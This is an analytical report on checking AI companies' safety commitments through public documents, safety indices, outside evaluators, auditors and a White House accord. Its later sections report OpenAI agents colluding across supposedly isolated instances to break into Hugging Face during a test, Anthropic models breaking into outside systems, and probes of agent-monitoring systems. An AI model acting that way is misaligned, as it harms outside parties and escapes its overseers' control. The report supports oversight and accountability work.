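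Companies should almost always publish how many hours outside testers had and which versions of the model they could use. Belfield doubts that companies would consider this commercially sensitive, since they already include it in system cards. He also thinks that naming the testers adds little or no risk of cyberattack, because there are so few that attackers could guess who they are. The benefit of publishing the hours is large, because readers can easily misread a result such as Apollo's for GPT-6 Astra if they don't know how long the testing lasted. Four private companies searched Astra for jailbreaks, and OpenAI could have said how long they had without naming them or revealing their methods.

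It is also hard to justify hiding whether a government institute tested a model. An attacker learns almost nothing from a yes or no, and companies disclose the answer when it suits them. In answers published in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI named the American and British institutes as testers, along with METR and Apollo. A no is more likely to embarrass a company, but embarrassment is not a ground for exemption. Paragraph VIII also requires companies to explain how governments are involved, but a company could comply by describing its general practice without saying whether a government tested each model. A company could reasonably keep the institute's methods and detailed findings between itself and the government.

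### What to share before training

Most disclosure happens when a company releases a model, but the Seoul signatories also promised to assess risks before and during training, "as appropriate". Belfield proposes eight kinds of information that companies could share with the public or trusted actors before training begins.

| Information | Main benefit | Main objection | Who should receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
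| Expected start and end of training | Testers and public services can prepare | Competitors could change their release plans | Undecided |
| Expected compute | Shows whether the model will cross a legal threshold | Reveals cost and likely performance | Undecided |
| Description of training data | Indicates possible capabilities, such as in biology | Good data give a company an advantage | Undecided |
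| Expected capabilities and closeness to thresholds | Governments can prepare for new risks | Reveals cost and likely performance | Undecided |
| Plans for monitoring during training | Shows that the company is watching for surprises | Could reveal weaknesses to hackers | As widely as is safe |
| Location, owner, power source and size of the computing cluster | Governments know who is training models and where | Reveals cost and could help attackers | Trusted actors only, if publication would increase risk |
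| Security measures | Shows whether the company can prevent theft and sabotage | Details would help attackers | The public learns whether security is sufficient, and trusted actors get the details |
| Testers, their resources and their time | Shows how rigorous the testing will be | Little reason for secrecy | The public |

For the four undecided kinds, Belfield sees substantial benefits in publication but says only that someone must weigh them against the drawbacks. These are the items companies are most likely to consider commercially sensitive, so his proposal leaves the hardest disputes unresolved. He is more convincing when he argues that the work would not be a burden, since a company has to plan an expensive training run anyway and already holds all of this information.

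The proposal also lets outsiders check a company's claims against each other. For example, a company that expected to use 100,000 chips for 90 days, with each chip doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would use about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. If the company had declared a tenth of that, it might be planning to use the chips for other work too, but a government would know to ask. Belfield suggests comparing the length of training, the compute, the size of the dataset and the expected capabilities in this way. The check works only if one recipient has all the figures, so it would be impossible if a company gave the dates to the public and the compute to nobody.

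Sharing plans early would also let the public check whether a company kept to them. If a company announced that outside testers would have six weeks and they got three days, the public could ask why. The prospect of such questions might make companies avoid announcing precise plans. But plans may change for good reasons, and a company could then publish a revised plan with an explanation.

One item on the list already needs updating. Belfield asks for a description of the "pre-training" data, the large body of material from which a model first learns. Wan and colleagues note that developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. A company could therefore describe its pre-training data accurately without revealing that it later trained the model on thousands of hacking exercises.

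## What can be checked from public documents?

A reader with no access to a company's models or staff can check whether a promised report exists, when the company published it, which risks it covers, and whether a later version leaves something out, but not whether the testers did the work that the report describes. Several groups of researchers have used public documents to score companies. These scores are the most systematic record of how far companies have kept their promises, but they measure how well companies document their work, which doesn't necessarily show how careful they are.

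### The White House commitments at the end of 2024

The most direct check is of the White House commitments, which Wang and colleagues divided into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Each indicator is a verbatim excerpt from the text, and each commitment has two to seven of them. A company earned a point if its own published documents showed that it did what the excerpt describes. The researchers excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses so that each company controlled its own score, and they excluded anything published after 31 December 2024. They searched for documents by hand and also used a script to send an AI search service a standard question about each company and indicator.

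Two of the researchers independently scored all sixteen companies on all 30 indicators. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the others by discussion. About half of the final scores are positive, so two people scoring at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The researchers' agreement was roughly halfway between that level and perfect agreement. Their 117 disagreements average about seven per company, so a small gap between two companies means little.

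The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% (25 of 30 points), one point ahead of Anthropic. Google followed with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which joined a year after the first signatories, came last with 13%.

The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, while those that signed in September scored 45%. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. They suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, a high score doesn't show that signing changed what a company did.

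The results for testing and publication vary greatly from one indicator to the next.

| Indicator | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | 7 |
| External red-teaming | 8 |
| Red-teaming that covers every named risk | 2 |
| Sharing non-public information with government | 2 |
| Reporting capabilities | 16 |
| Reporting limitations | 12 |
| Reporting suitable uses | 12 |
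| Reporting unsuitable uses | 15 |
| Reporting safety evaluations | 5 |
| Reporting effects on societal risks | 7 |
| Reporting results of adversarial testing | 5 |

All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which they would have done anyway to sell the models. Only five reported safety evaluations, and only five reported the results of adversarial testing. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to report both, the only ones with full red-teaming coverage, and the only ones to show that they shared information with the government. They earned credit for this sharing through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, access to new models before and after release.

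Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and the three best, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, earned two of three possible points each. The body of the paper also gives an average of 22.9%, which is too high for those scores. The discrepancy comes from Palantir, which the text counts among the zeros. The score tables give it all three points by default because, as far as the researchers know, it doesn't develop frontier models.

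Default points affect other results too. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-made sound and images, but many companies got a full score only because their models don't produce either. Among the eight companies whose models do, the average was about 84%. Seven of Palantir's 14 points are defaults. The commitment on marking content has four indicators and the one on red-teaming has three, so a company whose models produce no images or sound gained more points by default than it could have earned with a perfect score on red-teaming. If the eight commitments counted equally, the average company would score 49% and Microsoft would overtake Google.

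### What the points are worth

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but the company may still have done the work. Salesforce, for example, had reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones. It earned no points for them because its publications did not show that the internal exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security, or that the external ones were part of an organised programme. The researchers may also have missed documents that companies had taken down or placed deep in their websites.

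How much a zero counts against a company depends on what the company promised. The signatories promised to protect their unreleased weights but not to publish how they do it, so a company with excellent security and no public description of it would score zero without breaking its promise. Commitment 6, however, is a promise to publish. If a company has released a model within scope and published no report on its safety tests, it has broken that promise, even if it ran tests in private. The low numbers for safety evaluations and adversarial testing are therefore better evidence of broken promises than the lower average for weight security.

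Security concerns also explain less of the nondisclosure than companies might claim. Each of the three indicators on model weights was met by at least one company. Google, for instance, earned a point for limiting access to the people who need it. Other companies could presumably publish as much without helping anyone steal the weights.

A point usually depends on the company's word. Anthropic earned the point for detecting insider threats because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicates that it has a programme for this, but the researchers could not check whether the programme would catch anyone. Seven companies earned a point for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, in most cases the Frontier Model Forum. Outsiders can confirm that a company is a member, but not what it tells the other members.

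The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company's other actions worked against it. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse there.

Some of the scoring looks inconsistent. Amazon did not get the point for covering every risk because Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use. They gave Anthropic that point without mentioning either in their justification, though elsewhere they credit the company with publishing tests of autonomous replication. They also found no evidence of external red-teaming at Amazon, yet they note in another entry that Amazon reports using it. Readers can find such problems because the researchers published a reason for every score.

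Scoring documents is still more reliable than accepting a company's assessment of itself. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information with other companies and governments by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues credited that material as public reporting, but it gave other companies no information that the public didn't also have. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, without making clear that the programme covered its AI systems. To make such claims easier to check, the researchers suggest that companies publish a report on what they did about each part of a promise six months after making it.

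### Have companies become more open since?

The White House scores describe the companies as they were when OpenAI's o1 was a flagship model. All the major developers have since replaced their models and rewritten many of their documents.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a newer measure, and its third edition appeared in December 2025. Wan and colleagues scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about building, testing and distributing their flagship models. The average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, but most scores were low, and xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each. The edition covers models as old as o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, but the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated it as current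 in mid-October 2026.

The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 overstates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's web page *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says that the researchers added indicators and made several existing ones harder to meet. They also scored four companies for the first time: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. Wan and colleagues report an average of 30 across Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta. If Alibaba and DeepSeek each scored about 30, the 2025 average without the four newcomers would be about 49. By this rough estimate, the newcomers account for almost half of the fall.

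But some of the decline is probably real. Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing facts they used to publish. The new criteria also don't obviously explain why some companies' scores fell much more than others'. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, but OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025.

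Much of the index covers matters outside the White House commitments, such as training data, energy use and economic impact, so a score of 41 does not mean that companies kept 41% of their promises. Its findings on testing are more relevant. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to disclose a wide range of evaluations, but often say little about the methods and give too little detail for an outsider to repeat them. In 2024, only five of the White House signatories reported safety evaluations. Those five and IBM are the only signatories in the 2025 index, so the wide disclosure in 2025 may not be progress.

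How researchers collect information also affects a company's score. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own reports and the index team prepared the other six. The three highest scorers all submitted their own reports, and none of the three lowest did. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepare their own reports and discuss their disclosures with the team score considerably higher. The score partly measures how willing a company is to answer a long questionnaire, so a customer who reads only the system card may find much less information than the score suggests.

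### Have their safety practices improved?

The most recent scores are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, which covers nine companies. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, designed the index to put pressure on companies through their reputations. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. The evidence included public material and companies' survey answers up to 3 June 2026. The experts graded each company in each domain, and the institute averaged the grades on the US grade-point scale, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F.

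| Company | Overall grade | Previous grade (December 2025) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D- | D |
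| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F | D- |

Of the eight companies in both editions, one improved, four declined and three kept the same grade. Some of these changes may be very small. A C+ begins at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. The companies' relative positions are more informative than the changes in grade. Three are well ahead of Meta, which is well ahead of the other five.

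The weakest domain is existential safety, which includes companies' strategies for controlling highly advanced AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have the best grade, a D+. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), an article about the previous edition, lists Meta, DeepSeek and xAI among the companies with some of the worst possible grades in this domain. All three received an F in July.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached certain red lines. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as the voluntary system starting to erode before governments had a durable replacement. Public documents are good evidence of such changes because anyone with the old version of a policy can compare it with the new one. Deciding how much a change should lower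 a grade takes more judgement. Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+, although the institute urged it to reverse its retreat on pausing.

These grades are harder to check than the White House scores. The reviewers chose their own weights for the evidence, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so a reader can examine the evidence and still not know why one company received a C and another a D+. The index also covers matters outside the voluntary commitments, such as companies' military contracts and their treatment of whistleblowers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify that any particular model is safe to use.

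### How good are the safety frameworks?

The easiest thing to check about a safety framework is whether it exists. Z.ai had not published one when the Future of Life Institute's reviewers finished collecting evidence, sixteen months after the Seoul deadline. It had signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu. The institute also advised Mistral, another signatory, to publish a "full" framework. The institute gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D- for their frameworks and DeepSeek an F, although it found that none of the three had published one. It explains that all three ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

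The frameworks' contents are harder to judge. The most detailed attempt is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by a team at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. The team graded the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

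These scores are low for two reasons. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Most of the typical company's shortfall below 54% is hard to excuse, because at least one other AI company has already made each of the missing commitments. The remaining 46 percentage points are for things that no framework fully includes, and it is less clear that companies should already have them. Aviation had decades of accidents to learn from, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field as young as AI safety.

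Governance has the widest gap between best and typical practice. A framework combining the best practices would score 75%, while the median score is 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive in charge of risk, though neither measure requires new science. METR found some form of internal or external accountability in all twelve frameworks it compared that month. The two results are compatible because a framework can discuss accountability without specifying who may overrule the chief executive.

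The criteria also include red-teaming to find dangers that nobody has listed in advance. Most companies scored close to zero on this. Their frameworks commit them to look for known problems, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, but not to let testers explore a model with no particular danger in mind. A company could therefore follow its framework exactly and still miss a new kind of risk.

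Vague wording also limits what outsiders can check. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate, and many use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. If a company writes that it may consider a pause and then doesn't pause, outsiders cannot show that it broke its word. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks are better for helping companies improve their own risk management than for holding them to account.

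They also warn that a company may do more or less than its written commitments require. Several of the frameworks they graded have since changed. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller versions as legal deadlines approached. The Future of Life Institute still found that some of these lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides, much the same gaps as six months earlier.

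### How good are the test reports?

Methods for grading the quality of test reports are less developed, partly because model cards were not designed for this purpose. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for a standard report on evaluations, notes that the original 2019 model card template has no dedicated place for safety evaluations and risk assessments. A company could therefore complete that template without reporting any tests for dangerous capabilities.

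The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues gives graders more specific things to look for in chemical and biological tests. One common flaw they mention is claiming that a model scores "above human average" without clearly saying which humans. If those humans were members of the public, readers learn little from the comparison about whether the model can replace an expert. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three detailed reports from that spring and found room for improvement in all of them.

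*Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a broader system that brings together published test results and scores how completely developers reported them. It warns that developers may engage in "safetywashing" by presenting a high completeness score as evidence of good testing. A developer could run a weak test, fully describe the prompts, number of attempts and scoring method, and earn a perfect score. The system also doesn't show whether a result meets a safety threshold, and it includes only results that someone has added to the collection it draws on.

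### Why the rankings differ

The assessments are most consistent about the leading companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ranked above Meta in both the White House scores for 2024 and the AI Safety Index of July 2026. The order of those three differs between the two, but only one point separated OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Anthropic's safety framework got the best grade from both SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute. At the other end, xAI tied for last on transparency in 2025 and failed the safety index in 2026.

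A company's rank can depend heavily on what is measured. IBM came first in the transparency index with 95 points, but it scored 53% in the White House scores, with no points for red-teaming. Some of that difference may reflect new disclosures during 2025. But most of the transparency index concerns matters other than red-teaming, and a company can describe its training data in detail without showing that it attacked its model to look for severe dangers. A business choosing a supplier may care more about the transparency score, while someone worried about biological weapons would learn more from the missing evidence of red-teaming.

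By contrast, the safety index gives Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, the best grade any company received in that domain, but the transparency index puts it in a middle group of seven companies that average 36 out of 100. The safety index gives Anthropic credit for publishing its system prompts and a specification of how its models should behave. The transparency index covers the data and computing power behind a model in much more detail. Anthropic also didn't submit its own report, which may have lowered its transparency score.

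Grades also depend on the standard of comparison. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic's framework a B-, while SaferAI gave it 34%. The two grades cover different versions, because Anthropic rewrote the framework between them. But SaferAI compares companies with mature high-risk industries, and 34% was the highest score of any company.

Where the four assessments agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because they rely heavily on the same documents. If a company exaggerates the thoroughness of its testing in a system card, every team that reads the card may overrate that testing. The survey behind the safety index adds information, but that information also comes from the companies.

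Public documents also cannot reveal problems that a company has not yet discovered. In the July index, OpenAI ranked first in risk assessment because of its wide range of evaluations and its work with outside testers. That month, its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The grade may have fairly reflected what OpenAI had published by 3 June, but nobody could have learned from it that the company's test environment was insecure.

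## What can outside evaluators and auditors check?

Outside evaluators and auditors can check much more than the public can if a company lets them use unreleased models, read internal records and question its staff. Under the voluntary commitments, they need the company's permission for all of this, and the company usually limits what they may see and publish. Whistleblowers don't need permission for access in the same way, because they already work inside the company.

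An evaluator tests a company's model or reviews the company's own tests, while an auditor checks whether the company follows its stated rules.

| Method | Who grants access | What outsiders see | Who controls publication | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | The company | Models, sometimes without safeguards | The institute in its own reports, the company in its system card | Whatever the two keep between them |
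| Private evaluation | The company | Models, sometimes with their reasoning and some internal results | The evaluator, often after company review | Confidential information and most of the training process |
| Review of a risk report | The company | The unredacted report, internal documents, answers from staff | The reviewer, subject to redactions | Redacted evidence, and anything the company did not offer |
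| Embedded evaluation | The company | Internal systems, training records, staff | The evaluator or the company, depending on the agreement | At Anthropic: customer data, legal advice, model architecture |
| Investigation of an incident | The company | Transcripts and other records of the incident | The investigators, subject to redactions | Records the company does not hand over |
| Whistleblowing | Nobody, since employees already have it | Whatever the employee's job involves | The employee, at personal risk | Whatever the employee can't see or dares not reveal |

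### Government testers

A government institute doesn't need a company's money and may know more about weapons than private testers can, but it still needs the company's consent to test its models. UK AISI published results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April and May 2026. In September, however, Anthropic refused to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that there was unease about the refusal in the British government and at the institute.

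Anthropic probably broke no written promise by refusing. The Seoul signatories agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and the government they mention as a possible evaluator is the company's home government, which for Anthropic is the US government. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a system for the US government to examine frontier models before release, but it is also voluntary, according to law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

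### What did companies agree to at Bletchley?

The refusal revived an older question about what companies owe British testers. Outsiders cannot tell whether the developers that had given the institute no access by April 2024 broke a promise, because nobody published the terms of the Bletchley agreement.

The best evidence for a promise is a speech by Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, at the summit in November 2023. He announced "a landmark agreement" between like-minded governments and AI companies to work together on testing new models before release. A news report on the speech named eight companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. But it said they had agreed to "deepen" the access they already gave to the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, the institute's forerunner. A company could do that by giving testers a better connection to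 a model it had already released.

The government's press release was more cautious than the speech. It stated that governments and companies had recognised that both have a crucial role in testing the next generation of models, before and after deployment, which is weaker than a promise to give governments every new model by a certain date.

When reporters asked about the missing access, the companies did not deny having made an agreement. This suggests there was some kind of understanding, since a denial would otherwise have been the obvious defence. But they may have stayed silent to avoid contradicting a government they wanted to work with, or they may have agreed only to the general statement on testing. The companies probably went against the spirit of what Sunak announced, but nobody can show that they broke a specific written commitment. A published list of the companies, the models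 covered and the length of access would have made clear whether they did.

### Private evaluators

Private evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio can usually describe the terms of their access, which often include little time for testing. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra, received four, and reduced the scope of its assessment. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, according to AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that several evaluators, including SecureBio, have adopted voluntarily.

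The public knows this because SecureBio answered AEF-1's questions about testing conditions and conflicts of interest. Its answers gave readers a reason to be careful with the results, but the standard did not get SecureBio more time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. He expects the shortage of time to get worse.

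Evaluators also cover only part of what a reader might want to know. In September 2026, METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. It did not assess the model's alignment, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. METR's testing therefore gives no assurance that Opus 5.5 stays within its instructions. METR did this work under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text.

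For a broader report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence about the danger of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside the companies. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could publish. They had no editorial control over the public report, so METR could reach an unfavourable conclusion. But a company could still stop METR from publishing the non-public evidence for that conclusion, and readers would then have to trust METR without seeing it.

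### Reviews of a company's own argument

Outside reviewers can also check whether Anthropic's evidence supports the conclusions in its risk reports, without testing the model from scratch. For a pilot review of Anthropic's first report on sabotage, METR (2025) received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

Anthropic gave reviewers an unredacted copy of its report arguing that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions and explained how its two reviews differed. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It recommended investigating more deeply whether the model recognised tests and whether it could hide misaligned reasoning.

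METR was more critical of another part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on the danger of AI that automates research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the way it framed questions and the difficulty of getting accurate estimates from such surveys. Anthropic had therefore not shown that the model was safe in the way it claimed, though this doesn't mean the model was dangerous. A reader of the public report might have suspected the same problem, but METR could look at more of the evidence.

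The reviewers still see mostly what the company gives them. METR acknowledged that its practices in the 2025 pilot would not withstand a developer that tried to manipulate the review. Such a developer could leave out an awkward document or put forward employees who didn't know about it.

METR has also attacked the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. According to METR's *Updates*, a staff member spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR reported in March 2026. In October METR reported similar results at OpenAI, after one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent three weeks there. Attacking a monitoring system is a better check than reading a description of it, because the description can be accurate and complete even if the system fails under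 attack.

To audit whether a company follows its safety framework, someone would have to compare the framework with internal records of which tests the company ran, when it ran them, what they showed and who decided to go ahead. Testing the model would not reveal a breach, because a company might break its own rules and still release a harmless model. A company might also follow weak rules perfectly and release a dangerous model, which would not breach the framework.

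### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed something closer to an audit. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) asks every frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately and called on governments to require it of other companies. He claimed that such evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

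OpenAI's Sam Altman called employee-like access for independent evaluators "a great idea" and said "we will do the same", according to The Guardian's *We must slow the pace*. The two companies have since kept their pledges to different degrees.

Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access. Evaluators at the first level investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. At the second, they see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators may challenge them publicly. Only METR has the third level, which adds access similar to an employee's. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Anthropic withholds model architecture because evaluators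 may also work for its competitors. Secrecy is also why METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work.

METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. Reviews like these predate the new arrangement, so they don't yet show what METR gained from inside access. A report on whether Anthropic followed its own framework, including any steps it missed, would be better evidence.

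**OpenAI** chose narrower projects. Besides Apollo and METR, its assessors are Transluce, which studies AI systems and oversight, and Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models. thezvi sets out their tasks:

- Apollo will examine four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would give them away if they did.
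- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using interim versions of the model, records of its attempts at tasks and monitoring logs.
- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

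This is useful work, and Apollo's four claims are precise enough that evidence could disprove any of them. But thezvi objects that the assessors are on short assignments, can't see the company's Slack messages and can talk to only some employees. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first job Amodei gave to embedded evaluators. OpenAI said that norms for such work are not yet standardised and that it was balancing deep access against security and confidentiality. Those are good reasons to start with a pilot, although Altman had promised more than that.

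METR had proposed a wider assessment of misalignment, including an analysis of internal incidents, but OpenAI limited the first phase to one training run. METR can set its own priorities within that run, though it might never see evidence of a problem that arose elsewhere.

### Investigations after an incident

An investigation after an incident starts with a known failure, so investigators don't have to guess what might go wrong. The best example is the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, after which METR and Redwood Research examined how OpenAI's agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had joined the attack, behavior that no test before release had revealed.

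Reuters reports that the investigation at OpenAI was planned for two days but took six, spread over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. With less time or less experience, they might have drawn confident conclusions from an incomplete record.

OpenAI also redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood reorganised and reworded parts of it after hearing OpenAI's comments, but said they had cut nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. Both organisations defended the findings and were positive about the access they eventually got. They also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. A company can therefore affect what evaluators publish without using a veto,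 because evaluators hope that it and other developers will invite them back.

METR had published a proposal for such investigations in July, a month before its report. Under the proposal, investigators would read transcripts, interview employees and study what in the training might have encouraged the behaviour. Tom's Guide reported in October that METR was also looking into the incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems. Both cases had outside victims, which made them hard to hide. A company has much less reason to invite investigators when a model misbehaves only on the company's own computers.

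### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal such incidents without being asked. They can also tell evaluators which records are missing or which employees to interview. But an employee may see only one part of the company, and outsiders often can't verify an accusation unless the company gives them access.

An accusation may also be too general to check. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his former employer, was acting responsibly about the threat from AI. That is a serious warning, but it doesn't identify a particular broken promise. Auditors could more easily investigate a claim that a company skipped a required test before a certain release.

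Fear of dismissal can keep employees quiet. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI fired three employees in autumn 2026 for breaking its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face.

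The public can't tell from these statements who is right. A company may reasonably dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, even to a safety organisation. But Balesni wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak to third parties. If so, evaluators will learn less from interviews, no matter how much formal access they have. The limits on what Apollo is allowed to publish from its talks with employees may add to the problem. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm what an employee said, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

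### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence turned outside checking into a promise by six companies. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its full title, which includes "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies agreed to four "layers of controls and audits":

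1. internal controls that monitor each model and keep it from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders.

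The third layer goes further than the Seoul commitments, which let a company say that outsiders play no role. The fourth may matter as much, because an evaluator who finds a serious problem can report it to directors who don't run the safety team, so the people responsible for the mistake can't easily hide it.

But the auditor assesses only whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what is intended. If it designs a monitor to check one in every thousand conversations, a monitor that does so is operating as intended, even if it misses most attacks. A good auditor would point this out, but the signatories set no minimum for how much a control should catch.

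The companies also did not promise to publish the auditor's findings. Reports go to the board committee, so a damning audit could satisfy the third and fourth layers without the public learning of it. As Business Standard notes, there is no common auditor or testing method, so audits of different companies may be hard to compare. A company faces no penalty for failing an audit or never hiring an auditor. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The accord's text says it may make sense to put the measures into law later.

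OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord. That is plausible for Apollo and METR, which will examine whether OpenAI can detect misbehaviour, but Goodfire's work is closer to technical help for OpenAI's researchers. Anthropic had also begun working with evaluators before the government set any deadlines.

Those deadlines came on 3 December, when officials met the six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what the White House said they had agreed:

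| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

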